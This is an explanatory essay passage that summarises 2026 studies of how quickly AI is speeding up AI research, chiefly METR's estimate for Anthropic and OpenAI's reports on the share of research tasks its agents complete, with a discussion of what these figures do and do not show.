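METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of an AI laboratory. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, compute and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between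 March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate comes from a combined benchmark score similar to Ho and colleagues' score, on which doubling the slope means effective compute doubles in half the time. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons from METR for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

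METR guessed that AI's help caused about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

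Some of the speed-up may have causes other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested whether straight or accelerating trends better predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures of capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. A new training method, like the one behind these models, can speed up progress even if AI doesn't contribute to AI research. METR likewise thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

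Even a speed-up caused entirely by AI wouldn't show that *r* is above 1. If AI took over all the research and cut the doubling time from a year to six months, the next two doublings would take 6.9 and 8.0 months with an *r* of 0.83, or 5.7 and 5.5 months with an *r* of 1.07. Telling these cases apart would require precise measurements over several doublings with compute and staff held constant, but in 2026 compute and staff were both growing.

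*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) measures the work that OpenAI's researchers give to AI agents, not the overall pace of progress. In October 2026 the agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

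These success rates are lower than one might expect from METR's time horizons, since the best models of spring 2026 already had 50 per cent horizons well above four hours. The rates are probably lower because METR's tasks are tidier than real research requests.

OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), shows that a laboratory can add a lot of AI work without a matching rise in progress. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked. Yet people still set the priorities and judged the results, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, as Tadepalli's model predicts when efficiency outpaces capability. OpenAI also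 says compute may become a more important limit.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent within a week. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop, which suggests that compute was already scarce.

OpenAI's count of AI work need not conflict with METR's estimate for Anthropic, although three days of AI work for every human day sounds like more than a doubling. OpenAI counted an input to research, while METR estimated the pace of results at a different company. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory also needs more research each year to keep the same pace, so part of the AI work would only prevent a slowdown.
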